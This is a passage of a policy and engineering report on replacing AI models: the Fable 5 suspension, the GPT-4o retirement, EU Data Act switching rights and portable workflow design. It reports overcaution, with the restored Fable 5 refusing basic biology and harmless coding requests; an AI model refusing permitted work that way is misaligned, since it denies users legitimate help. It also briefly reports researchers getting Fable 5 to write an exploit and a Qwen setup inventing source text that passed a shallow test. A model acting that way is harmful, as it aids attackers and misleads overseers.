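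That evening the software developer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. His script recorded the first failure at 9:59pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived (Willison, 2026). Customers following the news could have had a few hours to prepare, but everyone else found out when their requests failed.

#### Why a narrow order shut out everyone

The order applied to people by nationality, but Anthropic didn't know its users' nationalities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking access from other countries would still have left the models open to foreigners living in the United States.

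Business customers made compliance harder because a single company's software may send requests on behalf of thousands of employees or clients, and Anthropic can't see who is behind each one. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the compliance duties could apply to internal tools and autonomous agents as well as people who log in directly. Shutting the models off for everyone was the only way Anthropic could be sure of complying that night. Customers with no foreign staff lost access too, so they could not have learned from the order whether their own service was at risk.

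#### Why the disruption was limited

Anthropic's other models kept working, and Willison received an error message with an instruction to use one of them, Claude Opus 4.8. Customers who switched to it kept the same contract, account and interface. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few organisations could have built much that depended on it. Many could go back to the model they had used the week before.

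Customers whose software automatically adopted a vendor's latest model were most at risk. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for the suspended models in aliases, routing rules and fallback settings, and anywhere someone had typed the model's name. It also warned that even an available substitute might need review, because a company might have promised its own clients that it would use a particular model, or might work under sector rules that require it to validate a new one.

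The firm's advice to record when access ended and which model took over would matter to the insurer. At its usual rate, the assistant would handle about 6,300 claims in 19 days, and if a claimant later challenged the decision on one of them, the insurer would need to know which model had worked on it.

Another vendor's newest model might not have been available either. The US government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). For customers who needed the most capable model, one government's security concerns could restrict two suppliers at once.

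#### The terms of the return

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

The model came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. By Anthropic's account, it blocked the technique behind the order in more than 99% of cases, but it also stopped more harmless coding and debugging requests. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

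- early access to major new models, so that officials could test them before release
- prompt warnings about serious ways round its safeguards
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry

*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the restored model refused basic biology questions and was more restrictive about code. An organisation that had tested Fable 5 in its first three days had reason to test it again, because a model restored under the same name may not perform the same way.

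The seriousness of the original problem remains in dispute. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic replied that much weaker models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so most of the technical argument made public comes from Anthropic, which was contesting the order.

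### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older model from the app. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that OpenAI gave no notice. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it again, and Altman said the company would give "plenty of notice" if it ever retired the model.

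This switch posed few technical obstacles. Users kept the same app, account and old conversations, which ChatGPT automatically reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Programmers could still use GPT-4o through the API. An export tool would have done little to ease the move to GPT-5, because people missed the model itself and OpenAI had already moved everything else.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #Keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One user wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai argues that people who think this way can't picture moving their companion to another service, because they believe it exists only in that model. That would explain why few of the posts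 were about switching and many demanded that OpenAI reverse its decision.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) examined 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Only 2.3% of the posts with enough content to classify were mainly about alternatives. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 28% said that nothing else was equivalent.

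These posts came from people who had joined a protest, so we can't tell from them how common such feelings were among ChatGPT's users. Lai's came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) set out to test the claim that GPT-4o's successors were colder, and its title suggests that users were wrong about what had changed. It treats the protest as grief over a lost attachment, not as a rational judgement that the new models were less capable. If so, OpenAI could not have settled the matter with better test scores.

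#### The second retirement

OpenAI gave 15 days' notice of the second retirement, in February 2026. That is short for "plenty of notice", although business and education customers could keep the model inside their custom assistants until 3 April. OpenAI said it had responded to the earlier complaints by making newer models warmer and giving users more control over style, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

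That percentage makes the group look smaller than it was, since 0.1% of the 700 million weekly users that Willison mentioned in August 2025 would be about 700,000 people. The share was probably higher among people who could choose GPT-4o, because only paying customers had regained that option in August.

OpenAI gave two weeks' notice the second time, but the number of #Keep4o posts rose to its highest level in Wu's study period. Lai's results might have led one to expect a calmer reaction, because they suggest that the lack of choice caused part of the anger. Posts in which users said that OpenAI had "forced" or "imposed" the change were more than three times as likely as others to demand rights, though only 31 posts used such strong language. The campaign was better organised by the second time, and two weeks may have been too short to help. Still, the comparison gives little support to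 the idea that notice alone removes this kind of resistance.

Some users hoped to keep using the model through the API, but on 17 February OpenAI withdrew the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT. According to Wu, the most recent fixed version still available dated from November 2024, so it lacked ChatGPT's later updates.

This time OpenAI did not reverse the decision. The protest had kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months, during which most users moved on. That was a modest delay for a company that controlled the product and could withstand the complaints. An organisation whose own staff were attached to a system might find replacing it harder, because it would need their help. The Pentagon staff who preferred Claude for practical reasons delayed its removal without any public campaign.

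### Comparing the three removals

How long a system had been in use and whether a fallback was ready probably mattered more in these removals than the length of the notice period. Customers of Fable 5 had no notice, but many could carry on with an older model that evening, while the Pentagon had six months and missed its deadline. Fable 5 had been in use for three days, whereas Claude had been on classified networks for more than a year and GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 15 months. Fable 5's customers also had a fallback that was already running and that many of them had tested. The Pentagon had a signed contract with OpenAI, but it still had to get the replacement approved and rebuild work around it.

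The reversals could make future removals harder. OpenAI promised within a day or so to restore GPT-4o, and the government let Fable 5 return within three weeks. Someone ordered to abandon a system may reasonably wait to see whether the order lasts, as the federal technology chief who bet on a settlement did. That bet failed, and anyone who had made it would have had less time to prepare.

Three cases can't show how often removals go badly. All three made the news because somebody contested them, and quiet replacements don't, so the sample may make removal look harder than it usually is. But each owner or customer could turn to another capable model, so removal was easier in these cases than it would be if every suitable model became unavailable at once.

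The published accounts also include little about two of the three measures of replaceability, cost and lost quality. The dates show roughly how long each removal took, but no account gives the total cost of the Pentagon's move or compares Claude with its replacements on the same work. None of the three organisations set out to manage without AI. Some Pentagon staff had to go back to Excel for some tasks, but nobody reported how much slower they were or how many more mistakes they made.

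## What does the EU Data Act let an AI customer take away?

The EU's Data Act gives customers of cloud services a legal right to leave their provider and take their data with them. The rules are in Chapter VI (Articles 23 to 31) of the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023). They have applied since 12 September 2025 and bind any provider that serves customers in the EU, wherever it is based. The EU had first encouraged cloud companies to write their own codes of conduct on switching, but few adopted them.

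Lawmakers wrote these articles with ordinary cloud computing in mind, and the articles don't mention AI. What an AI customer gets from them depends on whether the service it uses meets the Act's definition of cloud computing and on what counts as the customer's data.

### How a customer would leave

Suppose the hypothetical insurer operates in the EU and wants to move its claims assistant from its current model vendor, which the Act covers, to a competitor. *Chapter VI*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the articles and the recitals that explain them, sets out four stages for the switch.

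| Stage | Time limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | At most two months | The insurer tells the vendor that it is leaving and names the new provider |
| Transition | At most 30 days, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible | The vendor exports the data, helps with the move and keeps the service running |
| Retrieval | At least 30 days | The insurer can still collect anything it left behind |
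| Deletion | After the retrieval period | The vendor erases the insurer's data, provided the switch succeeded |

A vendor that wants more than 30 days has to say so within 14 working days of the request and justify the delay. The insurer can also extend the transition once, for as long as it thinks it needs. If the vendor uses every day the Act allows, the switch takes about three months in the ordinary case and nine in the slowest. The assistant has to keep working throughout, which avoids the gap in service that Kim's late migrators risked, but up to 90,000 claims could pass through it after the insurer had decided to leave.

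The vendor only has to export the data in a machine-readable form. The insurer and its new provider are responsible for loading it into the new system. The insurer can also move everything to its own computers or have the vendor erase the data. An insurer that gave up AI altogether could therefore keep its records, but it would still need to find people to process the claims.

Customers can use much of this information before signing. The contract must list every category of data the customer can take, and the provider must publish the data formats in an online register. Where relevant, the provider must also warn customers about services that are very complex or costly to leave.

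The right helps only customers who choose to leave. A vendor can still retire a model, and could do so before a customer has had time to switch. If Anthropic gave its minimum 60 days' notice of a retirement and the insurer gave notice to leave the same day, under a contract with the maximum two-month notice period, the transition would begin at about the time the model shut down. The vendor must keep providing the service "under the contract" during a switch, but a contract that permits retirements would presumably still permit them then. Most developers in Kim's data moved to a newer model from the same vendor, which the Act doesn't count as switching.

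### What leaving costs

Cloud providers have often charged egress fees for moving data out of their systems. Since 11 January 2024 the Act has limited all switching charges, including egress fees, to the provider's own costs. From 12 January 2027 providers can't impose switching charges at all. Several large cloud companies already waive some of these fees for customers who leave, according to DLA Piper's *Cloud exit under the EU Data Act* (2026), but the value of a waiver depends on its conditions, such as whether it covers a partial exit.

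The ban has an exception for customers who use several services in parallel. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions Data Act* (2026) explains that a provider may still bill these customers for the cost of egress after January 2027, because their data may flow out constantly. The insurer could therefore leave its vendor without paying an egress fee, yet pay one every month to keep a second vendor's copy of its claims records up to date.

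Other costs remain. The insurer owes the ordinary service fee, about $167,000 a month, until the contract ends. That fee pays for claims the assistant handles, so it adds to the cost of switching only during the overlap, when the insurer pays two vendors for the same work. Vendors can also charge for extra help at a price agreed in advance, and for ending a fixed-term contract early. Egress fees were probably never the main obstacle for this kind of customer, since claims documents take up little space compared with a film archive. Testing the replacement and rebuilding its connections would cost far more, and the Act leaves those costs with the customer.

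### How much help the old vendor owes

The Act's most demanding standard is "functional equivalence". A new service meets it by offering at least a minimum level of functionality and, for the features both services share, "delivers a materially comparable outcome in response to the same input". Only providers of infrastructure, meaning basic resources such as servers and storage, have to help customers achieve this. They must take all reasonable measures in their power, including supplying documentation, technical support and, where appropriate, tools.

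The insurer would benefit from this duty if it ran an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) on rented servers. But that is also when it would need the duty least, because it could copy the same model to another company's servers and expect much the same answers.

A vendor that rents out the model itself almost certainly counts as a provider of a platform or of software, which has lighter obligations. It must offer free, open interfaces that let other software communicate with the service. Once the EU publishes a technical standard for that type of service in a central repository, the vendor has at least 12 months to become compatible with it. Until then, it must export the customer's data on request in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format". The European Commission says that no provider of any kind has to help a customer rebuild its service in the new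 provider's environment.

The lighter duty is easy to defend for language models, because two models seldom give the same answer to the same prompt and the old vendor can't see inside the new vendor's system to find out why. But it leaves the customer to establish that the new model is equivalent to the old one. Verint did this when it compared candidate models with its old one. A Data Act export would have supplied the stored questions and answers for such a test, but Verint would still have had to run the comparison itself.

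### Which AI services count

Chapter VI applies to a "data processing service". Article 2(8) defines this as a digital service that gives a customer on-demand network access to a shared pool of "configurable, scalable and elastic computing resources", which the customer can start and stop with little help from the provider. The European Commission counts applications among those resources, so software can qualify as well as servers. It also distinguishes a customer who uses such a service from one who only enjoys something the service makes possible, like listening to music.

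In *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, applies this test to AI products one at a time. He argues that the result depends on how the vendor builds and sells the service, and that the label "AI" is irrelevant.

A metered model API, such as the one the insurer uses, probably falls within the chapter. Customers sign up without help, pay by volume and can increase their use whenever they like. Gauci thinks it is hard to read the definition as excluding such a service, because the customer is in substance buying computing power. The Commission also treats as covered many ordinary software services whose customers have just as little contact with the underlying computers. This weakens the objection, which still has some force, that an API customer buys answers and never configures a computer.

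The case is stronger for a model hosted on a large cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, because the underlying cloud is already a data processing service and adding a model doesn't change that.

Enterprise assistants are harder to classify. Gauci looks at how much the customer controls. If a company's administrators can create workspaces, set how long data is kept, assign roles and deploy fine-tuned models, the product starts to resemble configurable computing. A legal research assistant that just returns drafts is closer to the music service. Many products fall between the two, and vendors can move them in either direction by adding or removing settings.

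Chapter VI of the Data Act probably doesn't cover a consumer chatbot in its default form, because the user has signed up for answers rather than computing resources. It therefore offered little to the people who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

Custom-built systems are partly exempt. If a provider has built most of a service's main features for one customer and doesn't sell it at scale through its catalogue, the ban on switching charges and the duties on functional equivalence and technical standards don't apply. The rules on notice, transition, export and deletion still apply. Trial versions are fully exempt if the provider offers them for testing and for a limited time. Some vendors' preview models may qualify.

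The Act gives rights to whoever has the contract. If the insurer bought its assistant from a software firm instead of renting a model directly, the software firm could use those rights against the model vendor. The insurer could use them only against the software firm, and only if the firm's own product met the definition.

None of this is settled, because the Commission's guidance isn't binding and the EU's Court of Justice will ultimately decide what "configurable" and "elastic" mean. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes the scope as "genuinely contested", because the definition could apply to either the underlying infrastructure or the service the customer receives. The second reading could exclude many software products.

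### Do a model's outputs belong in the export?

Gauci states that the Act gives customers no way to obtain "training data, model weights, or model outputs as such". If he is right about outputs, the insurer could take its claims files but not the assistant's past decisions on them. It would lose the best available means of judging a replacement and part of the audit trail it needs to explain why it refused past claims.

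Article 2(38) of the Act, however, defines exportable data as "the input and output data", along with metadata, that a customer generates or helps to generate by using the service. It excludes anything that is protected by intellectual property rights or is a trade secret of the provider or a third party. On any natural reading, a claims decision that the assistant wrote at the insurer's request is output data.

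Gauci relies on Recital 15, which excludes information derived by means of "proprietary, complex algorithms", a phrase that describes a language model rather well. The best argument for his reading is that the recital places such information outside "this Regulation", not just outside one chapter. But the recital is about connected products, such as cars and industrial machines with sensors. It is meant to let a machine's owner have the raw readings without forcing the manufacturer to hand over its analysis of them. It also refers to a "data holder" and a "user", the parties in Chapter II, whereas Chapter VI deals with a "provider" and a "customer".

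Article 1(2) applies Chapter II to data about connected products and related services, and Chapter VI to "any data and services processed by providers of data processing services". The European Commission likewise treats the exclusion of derived data as a limit on Chapter II. Recital 82, which does concern switching, repeats that exports should include output data and doesn't mention proprietary algorithms. Even if the recitals conflicted, they couldn't override the definition in an article.

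So Gauci's statement seems wrong for a business customer that wants its own outputs back. It may be right in a narrower sense, which is perhaps what "as such" means. The Act gives a customer a right to the data from its own use, but it gives nobody a general right to whatever a model produces.

### What the insurer could take

The answers below apply the definition to the insurer's deployment. No court has yet ruled on these points, and the answers for memory and weights are the least certain.

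| Item | Can the insurer take it? | Where a dispute might arise |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes, as input data | Unlikely, and the insurer probably has copies |
| Outputs | Yes | Reasoning that the vendor hides from customers |
| Logs | Yes, for records of the insurer's own use | Records that also reveal how the vendor's system works |
| Agent memory | Probably, as data that its use helped to generate | The vendor's rules for saving and retrieving memories |
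| Fine-tuning examples | Yes, as input data | Unlikely |
| Fine-tuned weights | Probably not, if the base model is proprietary | Small add-on files that hold only the changes |

A contract may exempt data about the service's internal functioning from export where this would risk revealing the provider's trade secrets, but the exemption mustn't impede or delay the switch. For logs, the insurer could expect a record of each request, reply and time, but the vendor could keep back its notes on how it routed the request between machines. DLA Piper expects difficult negotiations over the boundary between customer data, configuration, logs, models and the provider's know-how. Chapter VI gives customers a right to export data but doesn't oblige vendors to store logs during the contract, so a customer with a short retention setting may find little to export.

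The definition in Article 2(38) extends to data "indirectly generated, or cogenerated" through use of the service, which fits agent memory well. The model wrote the notes while working on claims that the insurer sent through the assistant. But exporting the notes helps less than it might seem, because they can't include facts the model never wrote down, and those omissions caused most of the loss in Goyal and Ray's tests. A search index would also be of little use without the embedding model that made it.

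Fine-tuned weights are the hardest item. They wouldn't exist without the customer's training examples, but they are also a modified copy of the vendor's model. The vendor will treat them as a trade secret, and under Article 30(6) a provider doesn't have to transfer digital assets of that kind. Gauci's view that the Act doesn't reach model weights is therefore probably correct for proprietary models, but it is too broad for open ones. "Digital assets" under the Act include applications and other digital items that the customer has a right to use independently of its contract with the provider. A customer that fine-tuned an open-weight model on a rented platform could have such a right under the model's licence, and would then have a good claim to take the tuned version.

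The customer may also be able to take its own settings, since the European Commission counts configuration, security settings and access rights as digital assets. Digital assets might also include the definition of a workflow the customer built on the vendor's platform, though a competitor's platform might not be able to run it.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The part that postponed deadlines in the AI Act has been in force since July 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The changes to cloud switching are in a separate part on data, which is still a proposal.

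The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, explains the two new exemptions. Both cover only platforms and software, and only contracts that the parties concluded on or before 12 September 2025:

- **Custom-made services.** These are standard products that the provider has adapted so heavily that the customer couldn't use most of the features without the adaptation. The existing exemption for custom-built services is a different one, for products made for a single customer.
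- **Smaller providers.** Small and medium-sized companies, and those a little larger, would not have to rewrite their old contracts.

The limits on switching charges would still apply to both groups. Because AI deployments change quickly, these exemptions would probably matter less for AI than for older business software. Neither exemption would affect the insurer if it signed its contract in 2026. But a customer that signed a long contract with a start-up for an adapted assistant in early 2025 could be without notice and export rights until the contract expired.

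The third change has no cut-off date. Providers of every size could put proportionate early-termination penalties into fixed-term contracts, as long as the penalties didn't become an obstacle to switching. A recital in the current Act already allows such penalties, and the amendment would move the principle into the binding text. If the insurer had signed for three years at $2 million a year and left after one, a penalty of a quarter of the remaining fees would cost it $1 million, far more than it would save on egress. The draft doesn't set a percentage above which a penalty is disproportionate.

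Greenberg Traurig points out an even more basic uncertainty that the amendments don't resolve: whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early at all, or can only insist on moving its data while the contract continues. The first reading looks better, because Article 25 treats the contract as terminated once the switch succeeds, and an early-termination penalty would make no sense if customers couldn't terminate early. Still, a cautious legal department may hesitate to use a right that is this hard to interpret. The European Law Institute's *ELI Response Proposed Revisions to the Digital Omnibus* lists legal certainty about customers' rights among the most urgent revisions to the chapter.

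EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after an earlier attempt had failed. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the late revisions mainly strengthened the protection of trade secrets and added a report on the burden that privacy rules place on small companies. The switching provisions therefore probably remain close to the summer draft. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament should adopt its own position in February 2027. Negotiations can't begin until it does, so the ban on switching charges will take effect in January 2027, before anyone can amend it.

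### Do portability rights lead customers to switch?

The Act's switching rules are too new to judge by results, so the best evidence comes from other markets. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which completed its cloud market investigation in July 2025, found that fewer than 1% of business customers switched providers in a year. The UK is outside the Data Act, so this figure shows how rarely customers switch without such a law, but not how much a law could change that. Some customers who stayed were no doubt satisfied, and others faced technical work that a ban on switching fees wouldn't remove.

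The most encouraging precedent is in mobile phones, where many countries now require operators to let departing customers keep their numbers. The economist Sean Lyons compared countries in 2006 and found that the rule increased switching and lowered prices where a transfer took about five days or less, but had no clear effect where it took longer. Minjung Park found in 2011 that US prices fell within seven months of the rule's introduction, by about 1% on the smallest plans and nearly 7% on the largest. Customers who stayed also gained from the lower prices, so a low switching rate doesn't by itself prove that a portability right has failed.

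The comparison makes the Data Act look more effective than it is, though. For many people, losing their phone number was the main obstacle to switching, and a number works identically on a new network. Exported prompts, logs and memory notes need testing and repair before another model can use them. And if speed matters as much as Lyons's results suggest, three months is a long time for a switch to take.

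Personal data is a closer match, and its record on portability is poor. Since May 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has let people take the personal data they gave one service and move it to another. When the Commission reviewed the law in 2020, it concluded that people weren't yet using this right to its full potential. Janis Wong and Tristan Henderson tested the right by sending 230 requests to different organisations. About three-quarters supplied the data, but in a wide range of formats, some of which didn't meet the law's requirements. Even a complete file is of little use if no other service lets the person upload it.

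Business customers are better placed than individuals because they have lawyers and engineers, and in finance a separate EU law, DORA, already requires exit strategies for critical services. The Data Act also requires the new provider to cooperate in good faith. But DLA Piper warns that even a well-drafted exit clause has limited value to a customer that has never mapped its data, tested the switching process or identified another provider. For AI, the Act will probably be most useful as a bargaining tool and as a guarantee that customers can keep their records. It makes the fairly easy part of leaving easier, but the difficulty of the rest depends on how the customer built its workflow.

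## How can an AI workflow be built and contracted to move?

The table below shows what the hypothetical insurer could keep, and what it would have to rebuild or retest, if it moved its claims assistant to another vendor's model.

| Layer | What the insurer can take, and in what form | What it must rebuild or retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Nothing | Every other layer, against the new model |
| Prompts | Text files | Wording that relied on the old model's habits |
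| Fine-tuned weights | None here; a firm that had tuned a model could take its training examples as text | A new round of tuning |
| Retrieval data | Policy wordings and past decisions, as ordinary documents | The search index, if the embedding model changes |
| Memory | Records with fixed fields, plus the original correspondence | Rules for saving and retrieving; what the new model can recall |
| Tool connections | Connector code, permissions and a description of each tool | Whether the new model picks the right tool and fills in the request correctly |
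| Surrounding code | Source code | Vendor-specific settings, format checks and error handling |
| Tests and logs | Past claims with agreed decisions; records of requests, replies and tool calls | The automated marker, if there is one |
| Staff skills | Nothing | Handlers' knowledge of the model's typical mistakes |

Nearly everything the insurer can take is text or code, so it is easy to export. The items in the right-hand column take most of the work. Kimberly Bloomston, the product and technology chief at the software company 6sense, told IT Brew that the hardest parts to switch are fine-tuned models, search indexes, prompts tuned to one model's quirks, and the history of past evaluations. Her company keeps all of these to a minimum.

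### Design choices that make a move easier

An abstraction layer is software between an application and the models it calls. The application sends every request to the layer in one format, and the layer translates the request into the format the chosen vendor expects and translates the reply back. The insurer can try another model by changing a setting in the layer, without changing the claims program. LiteLLM, an open-source example, covers more than 100 models. Few of the projects in Kim's data had such a layer. A layer helps only if every model call goes through it, including calls in code that an AI assistant wrote for one vendor's interface.

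Open protocols make tool connections reusable. One example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic developed as a standard way to connect assistants to outside systems. The insurer would put a small program, an MCP server, in front of its payment system. The server gives any compatible assistant a list of available actions and the information each one needs, then carries out the assistant's requests. *Can the Digital Markets Act Free Users' Data in the AI Age?* (Bendinelli, 2025) points out that a connection to Gmail therefore works the same way in Claude, Microsoft's Copilot or a program on the user's own computer. Permissions, such as a rule that the assistant may read emails but not send them, could move too.

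Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, covers messages between agents. An agent publishes a description of what it can do, and other agents can send it tasks regardless of which model it runs on. If the insurer's assistant passed work to a car repairer's agent, either company could change models without the other rewriting its software. Both protocols ensure only that the two sides can read each other's messages, so a new model may still choose the wrong tool.

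The customer can also keep instructions and memory in files it controls. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven agent programs, nearly all of them for coding. Eight supported MCP, and nine could load "skills", which are text files of instructions for particular tasks. In Google's Gemini CLI, the model saves lasting facts by editing ordinary text files. OpenAI's Codex, however, downloads its main prompts from OpenAI's servers. OpenAI can therefore change them for each new model without users installing anything, but users don't control when they change.

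A company that holds its data centrally can still depend on outside vendors. Emmanuel Frenehard, chief digital officer of the drug company Sanofi, told IT Brew that he had avoided early AI contracts and instead built an internal assistant on a central data store. He still finds it difficult to move away from outside vendors, because each business platform now sells its own agents and many of them work only on that platform.

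### Moving chats and memories between consumer assistants

According to Bendinelli, most AI chatbots in December 2025 let people export their conversations, usually as a structured file of prompts, replies and timestamps, but none could import such a file. He thought this would be easy to fix, since chats and memories are mostly plain text.

By late 2026, Google had added import tools to Gemini, and Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex could import sessions and settings from Anthropic's Claude Code. Vendors have a reason to build import tools, because these bring in new customers, but they have much less reason to make it easy to export from their own products.

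Bendinelli would like the EU's Digital Markets Act to fill that gap. The Act requires the largest platforms, once the European Commission designates them, to offer "continuous and real-time" portability. A person could then keep the same information in two assistants and judge them on quality. When he wrote, the Commission hadn't designated any AI assistant, although ChatGPT probably had enough users to qualify.

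Someone who can transfer either memories or full conversations should choose the conversations, because they include facts that the old model never saved as memories.

### Why an abstraction layer isn't enough

*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) describes an agent that the chipmaker Infineon ran on several models through a single gateway. The agent extracts values such as operating temperature from datasheets, the technical documents that manufacturers publish for electronic components. Changing models caused six failures. Four were obvious, including two in which the system rejected PDF files and one in which the agent couldn't interpret the model's replies. The other two produced no error message.

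One silent failure came from a setting that forced answers into a fixed format. On Anthropic's models, the setting affected only the final answer, so the agent could open a datasheet before answering. On the server that ran Alibaba's Qwen, the setting applied from the start of every reply and blocked the marker that begins a tool call. Qwen therefore answered without ever opening a datasheet, presumably from its training data, and invented source text to support its answers. The values were right, so it passed a test that only compared them with the datasheets.

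The same thing could happen with claims. If the insurer approved nine claims in ten, a model that approved every claim without reading it would agree with the handlers 90% of the time.

The other silent failure affected GPT-5.1. The gateway translated the agent's requests into a simpler format and lost the model's reasoning output. The agent finished its work and its answers passed, but the record of its reasoning was empty. An insurer that used those records to explain refusals might not notice they were empty until a claimant complained.

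Ye and Lin fixed this by connecting to OpenAI's own interface instead of using the gateway's common format. The fix is sensible, but it gives up some of the uniformity that makes a gateway useful. Another fault appeared later, even though the model hadn't changed. After an update to the server that ran Qwen, the model stopped making proper tool calls whenever the required answer format was long, yet each request still returned the standard success code.

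Faults like these can also distort a comparison between candidate models. In three runs of 25 questions each, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 answered everything correctly, while Qwen got 23, 19 and 15 right. Qwen's scores rose to 25, 24 and 24 when Ye and Lin turned off its reasoning mode, which had a known conflict with the server software. A customer who saw only the first scores might have rejected a usable model. This is one company's experience with one gateway, so we can't infer from it how often such failures happen.

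#### Adjustments for each model

Models also behave differently when the connection works perfectly, and developers write code to compensate. Barbaste and colleagues found many such adjustments in the programs that support several vendors:

- Hermes adds stricter instructions about using tools for GPT, Gemini, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek models but never for Claude. Comments in its code cite failures that its developers saw in particular models.
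- OpenCode has nine different base prompts and picks one from the model's name. It also gives GPT models a different tool for editing files and takes away the usual ones.
- Pi has about 20 compatibility settings per model, including ten ways of handling reasoning.

Barbaste and colleagues conclude that software that works with many vendors can use most of each vendor's special features, provided someone writes and maintains the extra code. OpenCode has about 1,400 lines of adjustments for different vendors. An insurer could use a shared layer whose developers do this work, but the insurer would then depend on them to keep up with new models.

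A simpler workflow could also leave less code to adjust when the model changes. Mini-SWE-Agent has about 100 lines, and its reported coding-test results are in the same range as those of programs a thousand times larger, though the tests used different models and were run on different dates. Mike Gualtieri of Forrester recommends writing precise prompts and, where necessary, splitting one agent into several simpler ones, because different models are then more likely to behave alike.

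### Why the customer's own tests matter most

A gateway, open protocols and portable files make it easier to try a replacement, but the insurer also needs a test suite to check whether the replacement is good enough. Bloomston told IT Brew that her company's test bank turns a model swap "from a leap of faith into a regression test". Without a test suite, the insurer would have to trust the new vendor or wait for complaints.

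Timing is another reason to put tests first. The insurer can rebuild a search index or a connector after the old model has gone, but it can no longer measure the old model's accuracy on a new kind of case. Unless it has stored enough of the old answers, it loses its standard for judging the replacement. Even when the insurer has no plans to switch models, the tests can catch a silent change like the one that broke Qwen's tool calls.

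Even with a perfect export, a team needs tests to know exactly where a replacement fails and what to repair. Good tests take up experts' time, though, and a test suite can't move a workflow by itself.

For the insurer, the suite would contain past claims with decisions that experienced handlers agree on, including rare and difficult ones. It should measure time and cost per completed claim as well as accuracy. Ye and Lin's experience shows that it should also record the steps behind each answer. Their check scans the log of tool calls and flags any correct answer where the model never opened the document or never searched a second time. It raised no false alarms in 207 normal runs and caught all 50 planted faults, but Ye and Lin had created those faults by removing the tools that the check looks for.

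The check also misses cases where a model uses its tools properly on the wrong document. Ye and Lin tested this by giving models empty pages or a different component's datasheet. The models answered in only 8 of 100 runs, but all eight answers were wrong, and six accurately reported what the wrong datasheet said. The insurer would therefore also need to check that the assistant had opened the right claimant's file.

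The number of cases matters too. If a model handles a set of varied cases without a mistake, a standard approximation gives the highest error rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of cases

A perfect score on 50 claims is thus compatible with an error rate as high as 6%, or 600 wrong decisions a month. A perfect score on 300 claims would lower that limit to 1%, or 100 a month. Repeating the same cases adds much less information. Ye and Lin had 207 runs without a false alarm, but these covered only 25 questions, so the false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 11%. If all the runs had been independent, the limit would have been 1.4%.

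The customer should keep its test cases and scoring method outside any vendor's product. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) notes that Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the day OpenAI's evaluation service was due to close. A customer of both companies could have lost a model and the tool for testing its replacement at the same time.

### What to put in the contract

Customers usually have the most bargaining power before they sign. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Building Exit Rights and Portability into AI Deals* recommends that they list what they would need from the vendor if they had to switch within 90 to 180 days, then write those items into the contract.

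The contract should require the vendor to help the customer leave, on a set timetable and either at agreed rates or with some hours included in the price. The old vendor should keep the service running for a limited period and cooperate with its replacement, for example by handing over configurations and explaining how the connections work. This goes further than the EU Data Act, which leaves most of the rebuilding to the customer. Agreeing the price of this help in advance also prevents the vendor from setting it after the customer has decided to leave.

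Rights in fine-tuned models are harder to obtain, so Morgan Lewis suggests asking instead for the training examples, prompts, test sets, past results, and logs relevant to performance and compliance. The contract should state that the customer has rights in the prompts, search indexes and test cases created for it, and should set formats and deadlines for exporting them. With these materials, the insurer could tune another model and check the result, which is most of what it would have needed the original model's weights to do.

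Kjell Carlsson of Gartner advises against long contracts while the technology is changing so fast. He also told IT Brew that vendors often subsidise early use, so teams can start many agents cheaply and leave the IT department to maintain them.

### US federal purchasing rules

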